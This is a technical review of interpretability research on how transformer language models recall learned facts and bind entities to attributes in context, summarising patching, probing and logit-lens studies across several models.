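Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found heads that mainly pass on the subject, whereas the heads in the athlete study pass on the answer. They filled 15 sentence templates with 15 countries and asked GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, for each capital. Path patching identified two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from zero). Both attended mostly to the country's name, and the more they attended to it, the more they raised the country's logit, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. The logit lens showed the country's name becoming prominent at the final token in layer 9 and the capital overtaking it in layer 10.

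Lv and colleagues compare recalling a fact to running a computer program in which attention supplies the argument ("France") and a later MLP applies a function ("get the capital"). To see what the MLPs do, they approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the incoming residual stream and the outputs of the heads in its layer, plus one fixed vector. In layer 9, ten of the twelve heads had negative weights, so the MLP partly erased their output. The head that passes on the country had the largest positive weight, only 0.08. The fixed vector in a later MLP moved the residual stream towards the correct capital.

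If the MLP can get from any country to its capital by adding the same fixed vector, the final step is hardly a lookup. This would work only if the direction from country to capital is roughly the same for France, Poland and Japan. Countries and capitals may be unusually regular in this way. It would be surprising if one vector could lead from every athlete to the right sport.

The head in layer 9 also does part of the mapping from country names to capitals. Its OV circuit produces some correct capitals even from the plain embedding of a country. The head in layer 10 has no such mapping and is active in many unrelated tasks.

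Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found a similar division of labour in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B when the models listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject. The MLPs at the final token then raised the logits of all three answers, including any already given. From layer 28 onwards, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, and the MLPs strengthened this effect.

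When a model names a second American city, it retrieves several cities and then removes those it has already listed, rather than looking up "second city" and finding a single value. Yan and Jia analysed only lists that were entirely correct, between 10% and 73% of the total depending on the model and topic, so the mechanism may be less orderly when a model's recall is less reliable.

| Study | What attention mainly passes to the final token | Where the subject leads to the answer |
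|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | The attribute | Early MLPs at the subject, and the heads' OV circuits |
| Google DeepMind | The sport | Mostly MLPs in layers 2 to 6, at the athlete's name |
| Lv and colleagues | The country's name | MLPs at the final token, and one head's OV circuit |
| Yan and Jia | The subject | MLPs at the final token |

The differences may partly reflect the choice of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more than the MLPs in Qwen models. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can store a set of facts in either the value matrices of its attention layer or its MLP, as long as the number of parameters there grows roughly in proportion to the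 number of facts. There is no obvious reason why training would store the facts for every relation in the same place.

### An answer made of several partial ones

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, raise a more basic objection to the idea of a lookup, which is that no single component may retrieve the answer. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Because the logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, they could calculate how much each component directly raised the logit of any given token. They also divided each head's contribution according to the positions it attended to. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

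- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise tokens associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- The MLPs at the final token raise many countries without favouring the correct one.

Only "Italy" benefits from all four. The table illustrates this with invented logits, as if the vocabulary contained just three tokens.

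| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 49% |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 5 | 98% |

None of the four sources is much use by itself, but together they make the answer nearly certain, partly because the softmax at the output turns a lead of four or five logits into a probability close to 1. Each source alone would do much worse with a real vocabulary, which has many more countries and many more words associated with the Colosseum.

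The model's predictions show traces of this process. For the Colosseum, "Italy" had the highest logit, followed by "Albania" and "Rome". For the Eiffel Tower, the order was "France", "Belgium", "Paris". An exact lookup of the Colosseum's country should not raise the logits of "Albania" or "Rome".

The subject heads also respond when their output doesn't help answer the question. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the output of the most important relation heads with their output for a different subject, the model's average performance did not fall. These relation heads therefore don't retrieve anything about the subject, although early results suggest that this is less true in larger models.

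A subject head can put nearly all its attention weight on "Colosseum" and still raise the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", because the single value vector it copies has a component in the direction of each. Sharp attention to one position therefore does not show that the head selected only one fact.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up partial answers needs fewer successive steps than finding the exact answer. Their example is a test of whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, and the two circuits can run at the same time.

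The study does not measure how much each kind of contribution matters, and the boundaries between the kinds are partly arbitrary. For example, a head counts as a subject head for a given relation if, through that head, the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation tokens do. The prompts cover categories with common, mostly one-word answers, such as countries and sports. There is strong evidence that the components' contributions add together, but it does not settle whether some facts depend mainly on a single head.

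Lv and colleagues found that the final layer of every model they tested, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, lowered the logit of the correct answer and moved the prediction towards common tokens. They think this protects the model from the large penalty that training imposes on confident mistakes.

### Does the relation select the head?

Subject heads may not respond to every question equally. Work on larger models suggests that the relation influences which heads attend to the subject, in addition to raising all the possible answers. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They replaced either the relation or the year and measured how each head's attention from the final token to the subject changed. In every layer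 of every model, changing the relation redistributed attention among the heads far more than changing the year did.

They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed only what these heads copied from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top prediction for 52% to 67% of new prompts. Doing the same to random heads with contributions of similar size changed it for 8% to 12%. So in these models, a QK circuit can compare the requested relation with the contents of the residual stream at the subject. The result of this comparison determines which heads attend to the subject, while the position they attend to stays the same.

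This is loose matching. A head that extracts sports should attend to an athlete when the question is about sport and to an attention sink when it isn't. But "basketball" appears in answer to a question about Michael Jordan's country, which shows that such a head can attend to the subject when it should not. Chughtai and colleagues also noticed that the relation sometimes affects the attention of subject heads, so the two studies differ mainly in emphasis.

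Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether linear probes could identify the relation between two entities just before the model produced the second one. They trained each probe on five examples of each of five relations, such as parent and child. Probes given the separate outputs of individual heads were right about 90% of the time in four models, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes were given only what the heads had copied from the last token of the first entity. Most of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words in the prompt, as the three-step account predicts. The probes do not show whether the model uses this information.

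### When the right answer depends on the date

A strict lookup needs a complete key, and "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is incomplete without a year, because the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Niwa and colleagues found that the year affects the answer by two routes.

On the first route, the subject's tokens attend to the year in the early and middle layers, so the stream at "Ronaldo" comes to favour the club he played for in that year. Niwa and colleagues showed this by copying the stream at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. The logit for the first year's club rose, the logit for the second year's club fell, and the logits for his other clubs barely changed. When they instead inserted a general marker for the year, such as "2010", estimated from other subjects, it produced at most about a quarter of the effect,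 so the year does more than add such a marker.

On the second route, the final token attends directly to the year from the middle layers onwards. The signal it collects there contains almost no information about clubs. When the researchers transferred only this signal between prompts, it restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers' logits. When they also held the MLPs at the final token fixed, it restored no more than 1%. So the MLPs in the upper layers have to turn the year into a preference for one club.

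The effects of the two routes add up, much as the partial answers about the Colosseum do. In three models, the gains from opening each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from opening both, and in the fourth the sum fell 7% short. Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the questions where at least one did. Each route's share of the gain depended on the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the gain for political offices but 20% to 46% for sports teams.

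This is hard to describe as a single lookup with the key "Ronaldo, 2010, club". The subject's stream and the MLPs at the end each contribute a preference, and usually neither determines the answer alone. But Niwa and colleagues always put the year before the subject. If the year came afterwards, the causal mask would keep information about it from reaching the subject's stream, and the model would have to rely on something else.

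### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

Often the prompt also contains an answer, which may contradict what the model learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick began prompts to GPT-2 and Pythia with false statements like "The capital of Poland is London" and measured how often the models repeated the false capital instead of giving the one from training.

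Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, asked whether models use different heads to answer from a passage than to recall what they learned in training. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they estimated how much each head contributed when the model answered from a passage that contradicted its training, and when it answered without any passage. They used the name "in-context heads" for the 100 heads whose contributions were most skewed towards answers from the passage, and "parametric heads" for the 100 most skewed towards answers without one. Each group made up 10% to 15% of all heads.

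Ablating a whole group of heads reduced a model's score by 44% to 69% on the kind of question the group was supposed to help answer. Without the parametric heads, the models still answered well from a passage, and did slightly better when the passage contradicted their training. But removing the in-context heads also made the models worse at answering from memory, probably because some of these heads process the question, which a model needs to do wherever the answer comes from. Other in-context heads copy words from the passage, as the retrieval heads described earlier do.

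Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the parametric heads' outputs on a statement about one person and added them while the model was answering a question about someone else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answers scored 38.8 out of 100 for containing the first person's details, compared with 6.7 for random heads. These heads evidently contribute information about a particular person. But the score is far from 100, which fits the view that a single head supplies only part of the information needed.

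Large attention weights did not reliably identify the heads that mattered. Ablating 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as ablating 100 heads selected by Wu and colleagues' attention-based score. If this is also true of recall from memory, ranking heads by the sharpness of their attention would miss some important ones.

### The same fact in another language

Recall in other languages tests whether the match depends on particular tokens. The Japanese and English names for Thailand have no tokens in common, so a model that matched tokens would have to store the country's main religion separately for each language. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 3.2 3B using 2,862 facts in six languages.

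When the model answered correctly in Japanese, the logit lens usually showed the English answer first. The English answer rose from about layer 10 and reached the top around layer 21, before the Japanese answer overtook it in the last few layers. This suggests that different spellings of a name lead to a shared representation of the entity, from which the model retrieves the fact. Such a match could still be exact in that it requires the same country, but it would not require the same token.

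Only 21.3% of the answers were correct. In about a fifth of the errors, the model found the right English answer but did not translate it into the language of the question, although it could often translate the same word when asked to. In the other errors, the English answer never became the top token. Some of the errors seem to arise in the second step of the three-step account. The English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the final position in layer 16 for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages.

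Lu and colleagues improved both stages by adding fixed vectors to the residual stream. One vector, which represented the difference between translation and recall, raised the rate of successful conversion from 40% to 68%. A second vector strengthened recall, and the two together raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Many of the facts were therefore already in the weights, but the model had failed to retrieve them.

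### Facts stored in the shape of the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to looking facts up in a long list of keys and values in the weights. In this alternative, the subject's vector already contains all the answers. Suppose a model has to learn Marie Curie's birthplace, occupation and native language. Her embedding can consist of three blocks, with the codes for "Warsaw", "physicist" and "Polish". When the model is asked for her occupation, the MLP keeps the second block and sets the other two to zero. It can do this by adding a large negative number to those two blocks, since its activation function turns negative numbers into zero.

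This MLP stores no facts about Curie or anyone else and works for any subject with the same arrangement of blocks. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the embeddings need only about R log N numbers each, where N is the number of subjects and R the number of relations. Squaring the number of subjects therefore only doubles the size of each embedding. The model can also replace the MLP with one attention head per relation, each copying its own block. Such a head closely resembles a subject head that extracts only sports.

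Small models learned a similar solution in training. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, embeddings of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, so that the rest of the model had to store the facts, 16 relations required embeddings of 512 numbers. They also froze a trained MLP, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated new subject embeddings to match. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it was selecting answers rather than storing them.

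When models had too little room, with embeddings of 24 to 48 numbers, 78% to 84% of their errors were true facts about the right subject that answered a different question, such as a birthplace in place of an occupation. The models confused subjects much less often. This resembles the way "Rome" and "Paris" compete with the correct country in Pythia, although the facts in this experiment were random pairs of symbols.

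In pretrained models, the evidence for this structure is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps from the stream at a subject's last token to the output direction of the correct attribute. On a standard set of Wikipedia facts that the models had learned, the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers and much less well on the embeddings. Real models would therefore have to build the subject's blocks layer by layer, as the early MLPs do in the three-step account.

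The geometric view also explains why questions with several steps are difficult. For a model to answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" immediately, the embedding of x would have to contain the relatives of x's relatives. With 16 relations, that means 256 blocks for two steps and 4,096 for three. The alternative is an MLP wide enough to store every fact. If the model is allowed to write the wife's name first, one layer is enough for any number of steps, because writing her name gives the model access to her embedding.

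### How far the description fits

The embedding table is the only part of this process that is literally an exact-match lookup. Each token has its own row, and similar tokens have similar rows only if training has made them so. For a name of several tokens, the early MLPs must do the equivalent, and the athlete study shows that they can do it almost without help from attention. It is uncertain how exact their match is. *Fact Finding* tested only names for which the model gave the right sport a fairly high probability, and a looser match might show up mainly on names that resemble those of famous players.

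The reversal curse also fits the comparison with a dictionary. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is" with "A", just as a dictionary does not help a reader find a word from its definition. Chughtai and colleagues point out that strengthening the path from A's tokens to the output "B" does not strengthen a path from B's tokens to the output "A". They consider their evidence for this explanation only suggestive.

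Exact-match lookup is mostly the wrong description of the attention heads that extract a learned fact. Their queries seem to match the kind of entity and the requested relation, while the subject's identity mainly affects the values. Their attention may well be sharp, but a short prompt with one subject is an easy test because it contains few other plausible matches. A head's output often makes several candidate answers more likely, or only the subject's name, and the correct answer stands out once the model has added up the contributions of many heads and MLPs. Recall does depend on something close to an exact match when the model identifies the subject.

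## How does a model find what belongs to an entity?

After reading "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", a language model can usually answer the question "What does Ann love?". Unlike a learned fact, the answer is in the text, so a head only has to copy it, but finding the right word is difficult. "Loves" comes before both foods, so a head that attends to whatever followed an earlier "loves" cannot distinguish between them. The model needs a link between "Ann" and "pie", which researchers call a binding. In the examples below, bindings do not change after the text first states them.

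### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks an entity and its attribute with the same tag, which they call a binding ID. "Ann" and "pie" would both carry tag 0, and "Pete" and "jam" would both carry tag 1. To find what Ann loves, the model would look for the food whose tag matches hers. In this account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the residual stream:

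stream at entity k = f(entity) + b_E(k)

stream at attribute k = g(attribute) + b_A(k)

The vectors f and g depend only on the word, and the tags b_E and b_A depend only on k, the number of the pair. An entity and its attribute can have different tag vectors for the same k, since a QK circuit could learn to match one with the other.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, with short texts about where two people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. In the first experiment, they replaced the residual stream at "France" in every layer with the stream at the first country in another text. The model then named the new country's capital for Alice and still answered "Bangkok" for Bob. This fits the proposal, because the first country has tag 0 in both texts.

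A second experiment checked whether the model pairs words that are close together. LLaMA encodes position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. The researchers changed these angles to make Alice and Bob appear to swap places, without altering their residual streams. The answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries in the same way only made the model somewhat more likely to choose whichever country appeared later, a general bias that the researchers correct for in their accuracy figures.

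In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags. They estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's representation and subtracted it from the second's, or did the same with the two people.

| Tags swapped | Correct for Alice | Correct for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
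| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, so the answer depends on whether the tags match, not on which tag a pair has. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The tags are graded, although the lookup resembles an exact match on an identifier. When the two pairs were given tags that were close together, the accuracy of LLaMA 13B fell to around 50%, which is chance. When the tags were far apart, accuracy was high, even for tags made by adding and subtracting multiples of real ones. A dot product would behave this way, because similar tags produce only a small difference in score.

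Tags estimated from one kind of text also work fairly well on another. In texts about three people and their countries, the model was 88% accurate with tags estimated from such texts, 80% with tags from texts about favourite foods, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. Chance was 33%. But Feng and Steinhardt also found that in a multiple-choice task with the options listed before the question, a related model stored each option's letter directly at the option's text, so it could answer without matching tags.

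### Tags for order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that such tags largely encode the order in which the text mentions things. Each of their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, starting with a statement such as "The coffee is in Box Z", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the residual stream at the box label in the final sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the labels were arranged along one direction by order of mention, regardless of the letters used.

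Dai and colleagues then moved the stream at "Z" along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the boxes contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. The answer was "coffee" before any steps, and one to six steps gave "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", respectively. The researchers explain that "map" repeated and "coat" never appeared because each place in the order covers a range of values. The tags are therefore positions on a continuous scale rather than discrete numbers.

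Order of mention is easy to confuse with token position, since later boxes also have later positions. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues added material to texts so that the second box in one had the same token position as the third box in another. They argue that the direction encodes order. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that apparent position hardly matters. The model may compute the order as it processes the text, and the tag then stays in the residual stream even if researchers move the token.

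*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise finds that questions lead models to an address based on order of mention, and that different texts share these addresses. They lie in a small subspace, where the addresses of later facts crowd together. This crowding should reduce the score gap between neighbouring facts, making them easier to confuse.

### From the question to the object

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified the heads that use this information in LLaMA 7B. Their texts also described seven boxes. The object came first in each statement ("The apple is in Box F") and the box came first in the question ("Box F contains the"), so the model could not answer by continuing a repeated phrase. They worked backwards from the output using path patching and found four groups of heads.

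| Group | Heads | Where the heads act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | First mention of the box | Gather information from the same statement |
| Position Detectors | 20 | Box label in the question | Bring information from the first mention |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | Final token | Copy that information from the box label |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | Final token | Attend to the object and copy it |

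The first three groups of heads pass information along through values. The information enters a query only in the last group, the Value Fetchers, where it determines which object they attend to. The circuit therefore seems to use two kinds of match. The Position Detectors connect two mentions of the same box, presumably by matching its letter, while the Value Fetchers find the object by its position in the text.

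Patching supports this division. When the researchers replaced the outputs of most Position Detectors and Transmitters with those from a text with different boxes and objects, the model tended to name the object at the corresponding place in its own text. Patching the Value Fetchers instead transferred the object itself from the other text. The role of the Structure Readers is less certain because the researchers inferred it only from where these heads attend.

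The 72 heads in the table (a few appear in more than one group) reproduced the model's accuracy of 66% when the researchers replaced all other heads' outputs with their averages. Random sets of the same size scored 0%. The circuit probably leaves out some heads that can help, since removing the Value Fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0% but the full model's only to 19%, a little above the 14% expected by chance.

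The same circuit also accounts for most of the performance of LLaMA 7B versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, which were 82% accurate. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from these versions into the original model raised its accuracy to match theirs. The improvement therefore seems to come from better retrieval by the existing circuit, not from a new one.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of this retrieval, called a lookback. The model copies a piece of information, such as an order tag, to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. A head then computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and copies the payload from the position whose key matches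 the query.

An induction head computes its query from the current token. In a lookback, the query and key can both come from copies of a tag, so the two positions don't have to contain or follow the same word.

The researchers used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and cannot see each other. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. When Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, answers such a question, it performs two lookbacks:

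1. Each drink's position stores the order tags of its character and container, next to the order tag of the drink. The tags from the question match those of the character and container, and the final token retrieves the drink's tag.
2. The drink's tag now serves as a pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the same tag at the drink's position, and the final token retrieves the drink itself.

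The first lookup returns another key, and the second returns a word. To test this, Prakash and colleagues replaced the final token's residual stream with the one from a second story, which had different drinks and the characters in reverse order. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the second story, the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the stream contained the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is not the correct answer for either story. The patch must have transferred something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

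This is strong evidence for an order tag, though it comes from stories with only two candidates and from 80 cases the model already answered correctly. Another lookback seems to operate when the story states that one character can see the other, but the researchers are less sure what its payload contains.

The evidence also suggests that models look up bindings when they need them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested how well the colours of two objects could be read from the residual stream at one of them. That object's own colours were only slightly easier to read than the other's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A model that kept each object's properties in a separate, lasting slot should have shown a much clearer difference.

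### Twenty pairs instead of two

Order tags work well in short lists, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that they become unreliable in longer ones. The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on lists of up to 20 groups. A group is a pair or triple that belongs together, such as a person and a food. They compared three ways in which a model could find the answer:

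- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", to find the group that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

These mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the experiment uses pairs of texts for which they give different answers. Suppose the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The other text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. Patching the final token's residual stream from the second text into the first can have four results.

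| What determines the answer after patching | Answer |
|---|---|
| The place of Ann's group in the second text (second) | jam |
| The word "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| The original question, if the patch has no effect | tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers matched none of the mechanisms but came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the order tag still narrowed down the choice. Linear probes also had more trouble telling middle groups apart as the list grew, so the tags themselves seem to be part of the problem.

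The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for much of this imprecision. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the logits of the candidate answers over many runs, each of these two mechanisms raised a single candidate and left its neighbours almost unchanged, while the positional mechanism produced a broad peak across neighbouring candidates.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because of the causal mask. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?". "Tim" comes before "tea" in the statement, so the stream at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", and a search for "tea" cannot find "Tim" directly. Instead, the stream at "tea" receives a pointer to "Tim". The "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer from the earlier "tea", and the final token uses it to find "Tim".

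Attention knockout in Gemma 2 2B confirmed the extra step. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that rely more on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% with attention blocked from the word in the question to all the entities in the list. Accordingly, the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when it came last.

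### A formula for mixing the three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each candidate answer a score. For the candidate in group i, the score is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each expression 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w determine how much each mechanism counts, and those for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms vary with the group. The width of the bell curve also depends on the place in the list:

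σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here n is the number of groups. The researchers fitted α, β, γ and the weights to the model's outputs. The fitted curve was narrow at the start, wider in the middle, and narrower again towards the end.

A broad signal and a narrow one can complement each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct answer is in group 10 of 20, the positional bell curve has a height of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the lexical mechanism adds 4 to the correct group's score. The softmax gives the correct answer 25% and each of its neighbours 18% from the positional scores alone. The correct answer gets 74% from the lexical score alone and 95% from both together.

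To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patching experiments for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the probabilities. They set some combinations aside for testing. The table shows how similar the predictions were to the outputs of Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, where 1 means identical. Each figure is an average over questions about the first, second and third item in a group.

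| Version of the formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with position pointing to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Bell-shaped position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Exact position alone, the account most earlier work supported, did worse than a uniform guess because it gave no probability to the neighbouring groups the model often chose. Even the full formula describes average behaviour and may be much less accurate for any single text.

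### Is it a pointer or the answer?

In the first patching experiment on the reflexive mechanism, the model could answer "pie" because the patched stream contained either a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. To distinguish these explanations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the original text never mentions. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to match in the original text, but the model could still answer "cod" if the stream already contained the word.

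Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did, so a general tendency to avoid words missing from the text cannot explain the first result. The difference suggests that the stream contains a pointer at one layer and the answer at the next. When the lexical or reflexive mechanism had no match, the model relied on the imprecise positional signal instead.

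This is the clearest sign of a true lookup in entity tracking, because retrieval depends on a matching target in the text. But the experiment only compared a target that was present with one that was absent. It did not test whether a pointer to "cod" would match "haddock", so it does not show that the match is exact.

### Filler text and newer models

Most of these texts are lists of short statements with nothing in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested longer texts, up to about 10,000 tokens, by adding sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The same three mechanisms still explained the results, but the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. In the longest texts, there was almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why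 models often miss information in the middle of long texts. When they padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results depended more on the number of groups than on the number of tokens.

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on the model's design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 models and 29 tasks. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models that use the same kind of rotary position encoding in every layer. The lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in all nine models that vary the encoding between layers, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The positional mechanism's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

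A controlled comparison suggests that position encoding causes at least part of this difference. In small models that were otherwise alike, restricting attention to nearby tokens in half the layers did not reduce reliance on position. When position encoding was also removed from the other layers, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones fell from 0.30 to 0.14. The models with position encoding removed from those layers were better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at telling similar keys apart. Matching on words can therefore be imprecise too, although its errors involve similar words rather than neighbouring groups.

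*Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single token position can carry information about several entities. Smaller models struggled with a task that seems to require several bindings at one position, but newer frontier models can do it. The frontier models may have a better version of the same mechanism, or a different one.

### Peaks in the output and peaks in attention

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured the narrow lexical and reflexive peaks in the model's output logits for the candidate answers, not in the attention weights of any head. These peaks don't show that entity tracking uses sharp attention, because many heads with diffuse attention can together produce a sharp output.

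Suppose each of the 40 Value Fetchers in LLaMA 7B gives the correct object 25% of its attention and each of the other six objects 12.5%. If each head raises an object's logit by the attention weight it gives that object, the correct object's logit rises by 10 and each of the others by 5. The softmax at the output turns this lead of 5 into a probability of 96% for the correct object, although each head gives that object only a quarter of its attention.

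The broad positional hump is equally ambiguous, because it is an average over many runs. A head could put 99% of its attention on one group in every run and the average would still be broad, if the head sometimes picked a group a place or two too early and sometimes a place or two too late. The output measurements show only how the model as a whole chooses between candidates, not how sharply its heads attend.

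In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in boxes and selected the attention heads that attended to the correct box with an accuracy of at least 30%. Only nine heads met this fairly low threshold, which does not require sharp attention.

To isolate the role of order, they multiplied each entry of the query by each entry of the key and averaged the resulting matrices, once for boxes whose order matched that of the object in the question and once for boxes whose order did not:

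ΔC = average of qkᵀ (matching) − average of qkᵀ (not matching)

Anything unrelated to order should cancel in the subtraction. A similar comparison, in which the researchers replaced the object in the question with another, isolated the match on words. In most heads, the order match used only two or three dimensions, and the word match nine or ten. These numbers levelled off as the researchers included more objects. All the order tags in a long list therefore have to share a few dimensions, which may be one reason neighbouring groups are hard to tell apart.

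Lee and colleagues then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping only the order part or only the word part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The two matches add up before the softmax, much like the token and meaning matches in the induction example about Aunt Mary Sue, so attention should be sharpest when they agree.

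The order and word parts of the query do not always match the same box. In one text, each part gave some of its score to a different wrong box. Other parts of the query also contributed to the scores, but the researchers could not explain them. The attention weights alone may not show such errors, because the softmax leaves little weight on a box that scores well on only one of the two matches.

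## What happens to the lookup when an entity's state changes?

Suppose a text reads "The apple is in Box 0. The pear is in Box 2. Move the apple to Box 1." If asked what Box 0 contains, a head that matches "Box 0" with its first mention will return "apple", which is out of date. The causal mask prevents the model from updating that mention after reading about the move. The model has to record the move at a later position or work out its effect when it processes the question.

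### Old values compete with new ones

In the simplest change, a variable gets a new value, as when someone states one food preference and later another. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models texts with many such updates and asked for the current value. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it answered with an old value of the right variable.

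When Qwen answered questions about preferences with an old value, the current value was still available inside the model. A linear probe on the last layer gave the current value an average probability of 85% on these questions. But old values received a larger share of the attention that went to old and current values, 19 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

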